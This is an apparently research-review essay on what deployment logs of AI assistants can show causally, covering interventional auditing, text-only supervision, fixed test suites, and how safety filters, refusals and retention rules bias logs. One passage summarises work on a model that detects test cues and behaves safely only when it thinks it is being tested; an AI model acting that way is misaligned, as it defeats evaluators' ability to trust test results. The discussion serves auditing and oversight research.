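Their starting point is the version space, the set of all candidate models that fit the log. When the variables are yes-or-no, each combination of causes missing from the log could lead to either value, so m missing combinations leave 2^m candidates. The dose example has two missing combinations and therefore four candidates. A longer log will eventually include some of the missing combinations, but not those that have probability zero given how people use the system.

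Each intervention has a size, in the simplest case the number of variables it changes from their logged values. The separation distance between two candidates is the size of the smallest intervention for which they predict different results. For a dangerous question with both features, the distance between the credential and vocabulary rules is 1, because deleting either feature is enough. For an ordinary question it is 2, because the assistant answers 90% of those regardless of the features, so the analyst has to change the drug as well as delete a feature.

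Khanzadeh and colleagues then prove a lower bound on error for anyone who relies on the log alone. Define the disagreement between two candidates as the share of permitted interventions on which their answers differ. Then:

```
worst-case expected error  ≥  ½ × largest disagreement between two candidates
```

To prove the bound, suppose candidates P and Q both fit the log. The analyst sees the same log whichever is true, and so reaches the same conclusion. The distances from that conclusion to P and to Q add up to at least the distance between P and Q, so the conclusion must be at least half that distance from one of them. A longer log can lower the bound only by adding new combinations, so if some combinations never occur, the bound may stay above zero however long the company keeps logging.

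Suppose a dangerous question has both features and the permitted edits are deleting the credential, deleting the vocabulary and deleting both. The credential and vocabulary rules give different results for the first two edits. Whatever rule the analyst infers from the log, another rule fits the log equally well, and if that rule is the true one, the analyst is wrong about at least a third of the edits.

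The only way below this bound is to intervene. The procedure, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), works as follows:

1. List the candidates that fit the log, and choose a radius R, the highest cost of any intervention that matters.
2. Find an intervention within R on which at least two surviving candidates disagree. By default, take the cheapest.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.
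4. Repeat until no intervention within R separates any of the survivors.

If the true model was on the original list, the analyst never discards it, because it always predicts correctly. At the end, every remaining model makes the same predictions as the true one for every intervention within R, including those nobody ran. The analyst can check the stopping condition without knowing which model is true. Several models may remain, but the analyst can use any of them for interventions within R.

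This guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates. If it isn't, the procedure may reject every candidate, which at least reveals the problem. It may also stop with several models that agree with each other but are all wrong, and nothing in the output then shows that the guarantee doesn't hold.

### An experiment with coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is small (0 to 4), it selects the left of the other two, and if it is large (5 to 9), it selects the right. The correct label is 1 when the selected digit is large. Each digit's ink colour is between green and red, and in the observed images large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green. A network could therefore label every observed image correctly using either shape or colour, just as the assistant could be using either credentials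 or vocabulary.

Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers recoloured a single digit or swapped it for one of the other size, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edited images. The shape rule and the ink rule give different labels for 26.6% of those images, so the networks had evidently learned to rely on ink, which the held-out test did not reveal.

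Exceptions in the data greatly reduced the error on edits. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3% at 60,000 images. With one in a hundred, it fell to 13%. This suggests that the dose company could start with an easy step, searching the log for the few nurses who write in plain English, before concluding that the log can't be used to tell the models apart.

The researchers then audited 18 networks built so that a single internal value, which they call a percept, represents the network's interpretation of each digit. The auditor had a log of 3,000 images with the percepts and outputs. For the 15 networks whose structure matched the auditor's assumptions, ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how the network would respond to all permitted edits within a radius of 0.5. Changing a digit's ink halfway from green to red counts as a distance of 0.5. Choosing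 edits at random, with the same stopping rule, took over eight times as many. The version space contained the truth for 96% of the images, and every certificate was correct in all 1,728 of those runs. For the other 4% of images, 12% of the certificates were invalid.

A version with pure red and green ink matches the dose table almost exactly. Each of the three percepts can depend on shape alone, ink alone, both together, or either one, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates. ISS never needed more than six edits to certify every change to one or two variables. Six is also the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that can always distinguish 64 candidates.

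The other three of the 18 networks each had a percept for the pointer, but the part that chose between left and right ignored it and read the pointer's ink through a separate route. The percept and this route always agreed on observed images. ISS correctly certified how these networks respond to edited images. The researchers then allowed interventions that set the pointer's percept directly. Every candidate model predicted that this would change the network's choice, but it had no effect. Because the candidates agreed, nothing prompted ISS to test this prediction, and with a radius of 1, 97% of runs ended in a void certificate.

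Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69% of the void certificates. Random checks are therefore well worth running, but they can miss a void certificate. If a certificate fails on a share ρ of interventions, catching it with probability 1 − β takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks. For example, a 95% chance of catching a certificate that fails on 5% of interventions takes about 60 checks.

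It's a convincing demonstration on a small problem, but language models are harder to audit. The audited networks had a known structure and gave a fixed answer to each input, and the inputs could be edited in only a limited number of ways. A prompt can be edited in endlessly many ways, and each edit has to be run repeatedly because the model's answer can vary. Each certificate also covers only one starting image. To get the same assurance about 10,000 conversations, the dose company would have to repeat the audit from each one, or argue that a smaller sample represents the rest.

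### Text-only observers and fixed tests

Other recent papers find similar limits while studying honesty and safety. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) considers a supervisor who sees only the text a model writes. Its example is a question about the conclusions of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. If the study exists, an honest model should report what it found, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in both cases, so if it is right more than half the time in one, it is right less than half the time in the other. With documents to consult, the model could act differently in the two cases, but a supervisor who lacks the resources to check the claim sees the same plausible text either way, and so can't train the model to tell them apart.

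The proof is sound, but it covers only cases where the text is identical, and it doesn't show how common they are. In Mason and Anand's experiments, the text did carry some information about which answers were fabricated. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a signal ranks a random good answer above a random fabricated one. Response length alone scored 0.63, and combinations of text features reached at most 0.70. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 because it tended to be higher for fabrications, so reversing it would give a score between 0.64 and 0.72. The best signal was the model's uncertainty over each token, at 0.757, but a company can use it only if it saves the token probabilities when the model writes its answer.

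Another version of the problem arises when the observer can run tests but always runs the same ones. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors meant to tell whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer or merely accompanied it. Many such detectors edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If two models respond identically to every edit in the set, any detector that relies only on those responses must give them the same score, no matter how many times the edits are repeated.

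This is close to true by definition, but it's easy to forget when a test suite has thousands of items. Telling such models apart requires a wider set of edits or a look inside the model. Looking inside isn't automatically better in practice. Mohammad and colleagues built a detector that uses internal states, but its score did not differ significantly from that of a simple ensemble of detectors when both abstained equally often (p = 0.21).

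*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds the possibility that a model behaves differently because something in the input indicates a test. In one example, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but appear only half the time in real use. An agent that avoids lava everywhere passes every test, and so does one that follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

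The general theorem assumes that testing is finite, that the model can respond to cues associated with testing, and that two possible models match on the tests but diverge elsewhere. The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result that doesn't make testing useless. A second, more practical result is that the less information the input carries about whether it is a test, the less the model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. If that information is 0.02 nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms), the probability of any given response can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

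This is a reason for the dose company to build test prompts from real logged conversations, which look like ordinary use because they come from it. But the log itself mainly shows how the assistant treats what users normally send, and little about how it treats rare requests.

### Do simplicity or knowledge of the architecture help?

An analyst can shorten this list of candidates by preferring simple explanations or by using some knowledge of how the system works, though these help by different amounts.

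Preferring simpler rules doesn't identify the right one in the case that matters most to the dose company. It eliminates "both together" and "either one", but the credential rule and the vocabulary rule each depend on a single feature, and they differ on whether removing credentials would have any effect. It's also unclear whose idea of simplicity should count. The networks learned to read ink in the digit task, though a person might find it more natural to read a digit's size. Someone who knew how image networks learn might well have guessed this. Such knowledge is a good reason to test one candidate before another, but the guess still has to be tested.

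*The Causal Description Gap* measures this by description length, the amount of information needed to specify a model. The gap is the extra information someone needs to answer every question about interventions once they know the answer to every question about observations. For some families of models, the worst-case gap is large enough that training on observations alone need not produce competence at predicting interventions.

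Stronger assumptions can rule out more models. One is faithfulness, the assumption that any independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that cancel exactly. This is defensible because, for a given graph, exact cancellation has measure zero. But exact cancellation is more plausible in an engineered product than in nature, since a company that adjusts its system prompt until clinicians and other users get doses at the same rate is deliberately creating one. Ibeling and Icard also cite a result that observational data identify the whole model if all relationships are linear, the noise isn't Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. A language model, however, is plainly not linear. They also show that assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions in general can't be verified statistically.

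Narrowing the list can also give false reassurance. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the set of predictors that fit the same data equally well from the set of mechanisms that could have produced the same evidence. Choosing a different type of predictor can shrink the first set without shrinking the second. For example, if the analyst chose a type with no term for vocabulary, the vocabulary rule would disappear from the dose analysis, but the network might still be using it.

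Knowing the architecture is more useful, because the company can check it by reading its own code. The company knows that the answer can't affect the prompt that came before it, and that the user's job can affect the network only through the context. This removes most of the ambiguity about causal arrows for claims about the network, but not for claims about users. It also reveals little about how the network would respond to inputs that never occur. In the digit experiment, the auditor knew which variables fed into which and how the network combined them, but each candidate still had 72 percept values to fill in, and the log left 69 of them free or only bounded.

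A company that has the model's weights knows, in a sense, everything about how the network maps inputs to outputs. It can find out how the model responds to a message that includes a credential but no clinical vocabulary by sending one. It would then be learning the answer from an experiment on the model rather than from the log.

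## How filters between the model and the log distort the data

The dose company's table of 10,000 conversations came from a complete log, but few real logs are complete. The distortion a filter causes depends more on how it selects conversations to remove than on how many it removes. A company that stores a random tenth of its traffic loses only precision. But a filter that deletes under 7% of the dose company's conversations can reverse the sign of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

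### Selection on inputs, outputs and later events

Suppose the company saves every conversation about dangerous doses and a random tenth of those about ordinary doses. Entry then depends only on the context X and on chance. Among conversations with the same context, the rule saves every kind of answer equally often, so:

```
P(M = m | X = x, S = 1)  =  P(M = m | X = x)
```

The dose rates within each topic stay the same, but the average over topics changes. The log now holds 820 ordinary questions and 1,800 dangerous ones, so dangerous questions make up 69% of the rows instead of 18%. An analyst who averages over the log's mix of topics gets an effect of 13.7 points instead of 3.6.

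*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) defines selection bias broadly enough to include this case. It also distinguishes the effect in the whole population from the effect in the selected group. In its example, a government studies free fitness centres through a demanding online survey that mostly wealthier people complete. Those people already have ways to exercise, so the centres may benefit them less than the population as a whole.

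The damage is worse when entry depends on the output. By Bayes' rule:

```
P(M = m | X = x, S = 1)  =  P(M = m | X = x) × P(S = 1 | m, x) / P(S = 1 | x)
```

The fraction at the end is above 1 for answers that the log keeps more often than average in that context, and below 1 for answers that it keeps less often. The logged answers therefore differ in distribution from what the network writes even for one fixed context, and comparing only answers from the same context can't correct this.

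Filtering on a later event, such as a complaint or a deletion, usually counts as selection on the output too, because the event depends partly on the answer. It also depends on the user. If the company saves only conversations with complaints, and nurses complain about different things than plumbers do, the logged answers to nurses and to plumbers will differ for identical contexts, even though the network treats both groups the same.

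### Where conversations and answers disappear

| Filter | What entry depends on | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses a service that keeps logs | User and intended question | Mix of users and topics |
| User publishes a conversation | Answer and the user's opinion of it | Quality of answers, even for a fixed prompt |
| Input classifier | Context | Support, since blocked contexts have no raw output |
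| Refusal by the model | Nothing, unless the analyst drops refusals | Dose rate looks too high if the analyst drops them |
| Output classifier | Raw output, often with the context | Rate of whatever the classifier targets |
| Substituted answer | Context or raw output | Comparisons between models |
| User leaves | Answer and the user's patience | Later turns and ratings |
| Privacy exclusion | User, topic and sometimes regret | Mix of users, rates on sensitive topics |
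| Retention rule | Age, safety flags, model version | Trends and comparisons between versions |
| Sampling for review | Complaints, ratings, flags | Failure rates, and associations between the reasons for review |

Users can affect which conversations enter a log both before and after the model answers. *WildChat* (2024) describes a public collection of over a million conversations with GPT models, gathered through a free service that needed no account. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, notes that this arrangement may encourage people to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks, which changes the mix of questions. *ShareChat* (2025) uses conversations that people published through share links, and warns that they probably chose ones they considered appropriate or valuable. Because they had already read the answers when they chose, bad answers to the same prompt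 are less likely to appear.

Classifiers act next. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several Claude models have separate safety classifiers that can decline a request. When a classifier declines before the network has produced any output, the response is empty, so even a perfect log would have no raw output to record. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger these safeguards on average. A low average can hide heavy filtering of one topic. Five per cent of the dose company's traffic is 500 conversations, and if all of them concerned dangerous doses, the filter would be acting on 28% of the questions about dangerous doses.

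A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If the application receives the answer all at once instead of as a stream, the response omits the partial text, but the usage record still includes its tokens. A row with 300 output tokens and no text therefore indicates that the model wrote something the log is missing.

If the developer turns on fallback, another model answers some declined requests, and the response names that model. For about an hour afterwards, the service can send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model. Those turns carry no refusal marker because no model declined them, so an analyst who counts refusal markers could find only one in a conversation where the classifier affected ten turns.

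Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, when a request was about developing frontier language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company replaced this plan with a visible switch to another model after critics objected. Such a switch leaves some record, but silent weakening would be harder to detect than a missing row because the log would look complete.

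Some users also leave when a model refuses a request. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs from 15 models to estimate how often refusals cause this. Because of random sampling, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers near-identical prompts, which is close to an experiment. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Unadjusted gaps could be much larger. For Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the response.

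A study limited to longer conversations misses users who leave after one answer. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), which examines how earlier turns affect answers, required at least two user turns. Suppose the dose company applied the same rule, and 60% of users sent a second message after getting a dose, compared with 50% after not getting one. The dose rates for dangerous questions would rise from 50% and 30% to 54.5% and 34%. This distortion is fairly mild, and the gap between the groups barely changes. The paper's other exclusions would distort the company's data more, because they include high-stakes medical requests. Only 544 of the paper's 1,477 commercial conversations met all its rules.

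Some users persist after a refusal instead of leaving. In one group of GPT-3.5-turbo users, Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages that followed one were retries or escalations of the request. If nurses persist more than other users, the log will overrepresent their questions.

Privacy and retention rules can alter the log after a conversation ends. Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless its classifiers flag them for a policy violation, in which case it may keep the text for two years and the classifier scores for seven. A year later, an analyst could find that the only surviving incognito chats are flagged ones. Retention can also depend on the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists a mandatory 30-day retention period for traffic to those two models. Removing personal details can also change the variable under study. If a redaction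 tool cuts "Dr Patel here" from a message, it also removes the credential, and the analyst will put a doctor's conversation in the wrong group.

Researchers add their own filters when they clean public data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public version of WildChat-4.8M holds 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. Kireyev used the restricted full version because the toxic conversations contain most of the cases where a model could either refuse or answer. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped internet addresses linked to more than 161 conversations, or to more than three countries, states or languages, to avoid treating a shared network as one person. This removed 677,000 conversations. The rule is sensible for studying individuals, but it could easily exclude a hospital whose staff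 share one connection.

Ratings are another selected sample. If 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy users, and 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click a rating button, the company receives 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, which is 29% approval when the true figure is 80%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a real deployment where the ratings implied 34% quality and a corrected estimate was 83%. The 83% depends on the correction, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

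### Did the model refuse, or did a filter?

"I can't help with that" might be the network's own answer or a stock message from a filter, and an analysis of what the network writes must distinguish the two. If the network refused, its raw output contains no dose. If an input filter blocked the request, the raw output is undefined. If an output filter blocked the response, the raw output may have contained a dose.

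Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms that a refusal can take in its interface. A classifier refusal arrives as a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Failed input checks produce an error code, and the model's own refusals are ordinary text. A dashboard that counts errors will therefore miss both classifier refusals and the model's own refusals. Other tools may also use different labels. The evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records a final classifier refusal as "content_filter", so a search for "refusal" might miss it.

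Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, measured model refusals and moderation flags separately. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages, and sent the same pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier separate from the models. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while the endpoint flagged 2.4% of pages. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flagged content, but GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures. A log that holds only delivered answers would merge the refusals and flags into one refusal rate.

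The wording of a refusal is weak evidence about its cause. GPT-4.1 cited length when it refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages over 380 times. Some failures contain no refusal. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different text that described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China. Their refusal rates leave out such substitutions, and a search for apologetic phrases would also miss them.

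Refusals also changed without an announcement. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and the new refusals mentioned procedural details and "dosages". GPT-4.1's rate for the same topic rose shortly afterwards. Dai and colleagues then repeated some GPT-4.1 prompts 100 times each. It refused one page 75 times that it had never refused in the regular audit, so a single run per page can miss a high refusal rate. The repeats support their conclusion that GPT-4.1 had become more restrictive, but don't establish why.

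Automated labels also introduce errors. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) tested keyword labelling of refusals on 28,000 responses to benign requests, all from models with added safety defences. The keywords flagged 7,532 responses as refusals, but an audit with an AI judge estimated that only about 138 were. Keywords also missed real refusals, including 27 of 31 that came directly from the system. AI judges avoid some of these mistakes, but filters can block them too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a provider's filter stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from labelling only five examples, but they were among those where refusals matter most. Three involved the same query about abusing a code interpreter, and the other two involved queries about indiscriminate weapons and violent crime.

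A content filter can greatly lower a model's benchmark score. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles hidden in old letters, receipts and logbooks. A filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered, but 0.023 overall when blocked puzzles counted as zero. Eisner recommends reporting blocks as missing data instead of failures. But the 14 answers can't establish how the model would have done on the other 585, because the filter determined which puzzles got through. Blocking also depended on how the puzzles were written. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked all 120 puzzles in formal notation but let through some of the same puzzles in prose.

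The audit *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counted a question as a refusal when Microsoft's Azure filter blocked it before the model ran, but also recorded that the provider's filter was responsible. With the same labels, the dose company could include such rows when studying what users receive and exclude them when studying what the network writes.

Without that field, a change in the filter can be mistaken for a change in the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it also changed its safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. A company that switched from Fable 5 to 5.1 might see many more doses in its log and attribute the increase to the model. The reduction may not extend to other kinds of question. On Eisner's puzzles, the filter blocked 206 attempts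 for Fable 5 and 585 for Fable 5.1.

### How saving the interesting cases creates an association

Suppose the company has 1,000 conversations, of which 20% are long and 10% draw complaints. Length and complaints are independent. To save storage, a review team keeps only conversations that are long or draw complaints.

| | Complaint | No complaint | Complaint rate before | Complaint rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
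| Long | 20 | 180 | 10% | 10% |
| Short | 80 | 720, all discarded | 10% | 100% |

A short conversation could enter the data only by drawing a complaint, so among the 280 conversations that remain, long ones seem far less likely to cause complaints. S is a collider here, since both length and complaints affect it. An analyst who missed this might conclude that longer conversations satisfy users and tell the assistant to ask more questions.

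Keeping a few of the other conversations doesn't remove the problem. If the team also saved a random tenth of the 720, the log would contain 80 short conversations with a complaint and 72 without, a complaint rate of 53%.

A causal claim can be wrong even when it is limited to the reviewed conversations. *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection* (Cooper, 2000) illustrates this with a clinic that mainly sees people who are tired. Two independent causes of tiredness will usually be associated among the clinic's patients. Neither cause affects the other, so a causal reading of the association is wrong for the patients as well as for the public.

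### The dose example after filtering

Now suppose a safety process deletes 80% of the conversations in which the assistant answered a dangerous question with a dose. It deletes them at the same rate for users with and without a credential, and deletes no other conversations.

| Dangerous questions | Doses before | Non-doses | Doses left in the log | Logged dose rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 of 600 (16.7%) |
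| No credential | 240 | 560 | 48 | 48 of 608 (7.9%) |

The true difference is 20 points, but the log shows 8.8. The adjusted effect of a credential across both topics, weighted by their shares of the log, falls from 3.6 points to 1.1.

One measure survives. The odds of a dose are the number of answers with a dose divided by the number without. Before filtering, the odds were 500/500 = 1 with a credential and 240/560 = 0.43 without, so the odds ratio was 2.33. The filter multiplies the top of each fraction by 0.2 and leaves the bottom alone. The odds become 0.2 and 0.086, and their ratio is still 2.33. In general, if K is the share of conversations of a given kind that stay in the log:

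```
logged odds ratio  =  true odds ratio  ×  K(dose, credential) / K(no dose, credential)

--------------------------------------------

K(dose, no credential) / K(no dose, no credential)
```

Here the long fraction is 0.2/0.2 = 1. Medical researchers rely on the same cancellation in case-control studies, where they choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit. But the odds ratio doesn't determine the rates. It is 2.33 for rates of 50% and 30%, and also for rates of 16.7% and 7.9%. A company deciding whether to change its product needs to know which pair is right.

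The cancellation also requires the filter to delete the same share of dose answers in both groups. Suppose it deletes 95% of dose answers to users who stated a credential and still deletes 80% for the others. This could happen even if the filter never reads the credential, for example because answers to these users contain more numbers and units that match its rules. Only 25 dose answers then remain among 525 conversations with a credential, a rate of 4.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else, and the odds ratio falls to 0.58. Removing only 667 of the 10,000 conversations has made the network appear to give doses less often to users with a credential, when it actually gives them more often.

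The distortion also depends on whether a filter deletes the conversation or only replaces the answer. If the filter that removes 80% of doses from both groups swaps each one for a stock message and leaves the row in the log, the rates become 100 of 1,000 (10%) and 48 of 800 (6%). This time the ratio of the two rates stays at 1.67, while the odds ratio drops to 1.74. An analyst who doesn't know whether the rows were deleted or kept can't tell which ratio to trust. For a question about the whole service, though, the 4-point gap is correct, because it is the difference in how often users actually received doses.

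### When filtered logs train the next system

Companies use conversations to train new models, so a filter that distorts the log can also change how later models behave. Anthropic's future training excludes deleted chats, incognito chats and chats from users who opt out. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, interprets Anthropic's policy as making an exception for chats that the company flags for safety review or that users submit as feedback. If that reading is right, the only training data from users who opt out would be these flagged or submitted chats.

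In the dose example, training on the filtered log could quickly change the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the filter deletes 80% of dangerous dose answers from both groups, and the company trains a second model to imitate the remaining log. If the imitation is perfect, the second model gives a dose 16.7% of the time with a credential and 7.9% without, instead of 50% and 30%. After the same filter is applied to the second model's conversations, the rates in the new log are 3.8% and 1.7%. Doses have almost disappeared, although nobody decided that the assistant should stop giving them. Real training mixes in other data, so the drift would probably be slower, but more traffic under the same filter wouldn't stop it.

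Filters can learn from their own decisions in the same way. If a filter catches 60 of 100 harmful answers and reviewers label only what it catches, the other 40 never become training examples, and the filter appears to catch everything when tested on those labels. An input filter's unnecessary blocks are also hard to discover, because the model never produces the answer that might have been harmless.

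Filters can also change what the log records later in the same conversation. In its guidance on classifier refusals, Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the blocked turn, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Later rows then lack the original message that triggered the refusal. If a nurse stated their job in that message, the rest of the conversation will look as if the user gave no credential.

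### Drawing S and counting what is missing

Cooper's method puts selection into the causal graph as an ordinary variable, with arrows from whatever affects it, and uses the number of unselected cases as well as the data on selected ones. For a deployment log, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Draw the graph for all conversations, including those that never reached storage.
2. Add S, with a separate value for each route into the data. Cooper does this for patients from two clinics, and it works equally well for complaints, safety flags and random samples.
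3. Draw an arrow into S from everything that each filter reads. The people who run the filter are a better source for this than its name.
4. Add arrows out of S if selection changes later events, as when a reviewed conversation leads to a new system prompt.
5. Note whether each filter deletes the row, empties the answer or replaces it, and when its rules changed.
6. Trace the paths into S. If only the context and chance lead there, the rates within each context are sound. If the answer leads there, even through a complaint, they may not be.

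Several counts can reveal missing records without restoring any deleted text:

- Requests that reached the service, compared with rows in the log, by topic and credential. The company has to label these on arrival and keep the tallies.
- Attempts by each model, compared with stored answers. Anthropic's interface lists every attempt, including those that a classifier declined.
- Rows with output tokens but no text, and classifier scores with no conversation attached.
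- Ratings or reviews in each topic, divided by all conversations in that topic. Morandi and Viswanathan treat a wide spread in these shares as direct evidence of selection.
- Opt-outs and deletions in each week, next to the dates of model and filter changes.

In the dose example with equal 80% deletion, the service received 1,000 dangerous questions with a credential and 800 without, but the log holds only 600 and 608 of them. The log is missing 40% of the questions with a credential and 24% of those without, because the filter deleted the same share of doses in both groups and the group with a credential received more doses.

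The log could have been distorted even if the two groups' totals had matched. If the filter had deleted 48% of the conversations containing a dose in the credential group and 80% in the other, each group would have lost 24% of its conversations. The logged dose rates would then have been 34.2% and 7.9%, making the 20-point effect appear to be about 26 points.

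## Correcting for a filter whose rules are known

A company that runs its own filter usually knows what information the filter uses, and sometimes knows how often it deletes each kind of conversation. In the dose example, where a safety process deletes 80% of the dose answers to dangerous questions, that rate is enough to rebuild the original table. Other filters require counts from outside the log, and sometimes no correction is possible until someone examines the deleted records.

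### When the log alone is enough

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, call a quantity recoverable if a causal graph and the selected data, P(V | S = 1), together determine its value for the whole population. V stands for all the recorded variables, and the graph must include S. A second version of the definition adds unfiltered data on some variables. These data could come from a census or, for the dose company, from a tally of topics taken as requests arrive.

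The test for a conditional probability is short:

```
P(Y | X) is recoverable from the log alone
if and only if the graph makes Y independent of S given X.
It then equals P(Y | X, S = 1).
```

Suppose the company keeps every conversation with a credential and a random tenth of the others. Whether a conversation is logged depends only on the credential, T, so the dose rates in the log are still 70% with a credential and 84% without.

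If entry depends on the answer, the test fails, and the "only if" half means that no other method will work without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by building two models that produce the same log but disagree about the population. Two such models fit the dose log. In one, the assistant gives a dose in answer to 50% of dangerous questions with a credential, and the filter deletes 80% of those doses. In the other, the assistant gives a dose 16.7% of the time, and the filter deletes conversations at random. In both cases, 16.7% of the logged rows contain a dose.

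### Recovering a causal effect

The 70% and 84% are recoverable, but the difference between them is still the confounded −14 points. For causal effects, Bareinboim and colleagues give the selection-backdoor criterion, which deals with confounding and selection together. The analyst looks for a set of variables, Z, that meets four conditions:

- The members of Z that X doesn't affect block every backdoor path, meaning every non-causal route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.
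- Any members of Z that X does affect are independent of Y, given X and the rest of Z.
- Y is independent of S, given X and Z.
- The log contains X, Y and Z, and the analyst also has unfiltered data on Z.

The effect then follows from the usual adjustment formula, with rates from the log and weights from outside it:

```
P(Y | do(X = x))  =  sum over z of  P(Y | X = x, Z = z, S = 1) × P(Z = z)
```

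Here are two graphs for the dose assistant, where U is the user's job, W is the topic and M is whether the raw output contains a dose:

```
Passes:   T <-- U --> W      T --> M <-- W      W --> S
Fails:    T <-- U --> W      T --> M <-- W      M --> S
```

The first graph describes a company that saves every dangerous question and a random tenth of the ordinary ones. Adjusting for topic blocks the path through the user's job and separates the answer from S. The estimated effect was 13.7 points with the log's mix of topics, but the formula gives 3.6 points with the true shares of 82% and 18% from the arrival tally. In the second graph, an arrow runs directly from the answer to S, so no choice of Z can separate them.

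Recovering the effect of T on M requires the tally even in the first graph. *Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2018) proves that the effect of X on Y can't be recovered from selected data alone if Y and S remain connected after the analyst erases the first arrow of each causal path from X to Y. In the first graph, erasing T → M leaves M and S connected through M ← W → S. The paper also proves that an earlier algorithm, from *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian), is complete, which means that if it can't recover an effect from the selected data, no other method using the same data and graph can.

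The correction may need very little outside data. The log described earlier keeps every conversation with a credential and a tenth of the rest. Dangerous questions make up 39% of its 2,800 rows, which overstates their share of all conversations. But the topic mix within each group is accurate, because entry depends only on the credential. If the company also knows that 20% of all users state a credential, it can calculate the overall share of dangerous questions as 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Correa and colleagues use the same step to extend outside data to variables measured only in the log.

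Randomisation doesn't remove selection bias. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) simulates a trial of a pneumonia drug that enrols 70% of severely ill patients but only 30% of mildly ill ones. Half of all patients are severely ill, but 70% of those in the trial are. Assigning the drug at random makes the comparison fair for the enrolled patients, but they are more often severely ill than patients in general. The paper recovers the effect for all patients by taking the trial's result at each level of severity and weighting it by that level's share of all patients. An experiment on prompts taken from a filtered log needs the same correction.

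### Which conversations is the effect about?

The effect among logged conversations is sometimes easier to identify than the effect among all conversations. *s-ID* (Abouei, Mokhtarian and Kiyavash, 2023) studies when data from a selected group identify an effect within that group. In its example, data on smoking bans come only from countries with young populations. Those data identify a ban's effect on lung cancer in those countries, but not worldwide. If the data came only from countries with high smoking rates, they wouldn't identify the effect even in those countries, because a ban changes the smoking rate and so changes which countries enter the data.

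A formula that gives the correct causal effect for the whole population can be wrong for the selected group. *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (2024) gives an example in which P(Y | X) is the effect of X on Y in the whole population, but finding the effect in the selected group requires adjusting for a third variable.

In the dose log that keeps all dangerous questions, stating a credential doesn't affect whether a conversation is included, so the 13.7-point effect is correct for the conversations in that log. The filter that deletes dose answers is harder to correct for, because a credential makes a dose more likely and a dose makes deletion more likely. Changing the credential therefore changes which conversations are in the log.

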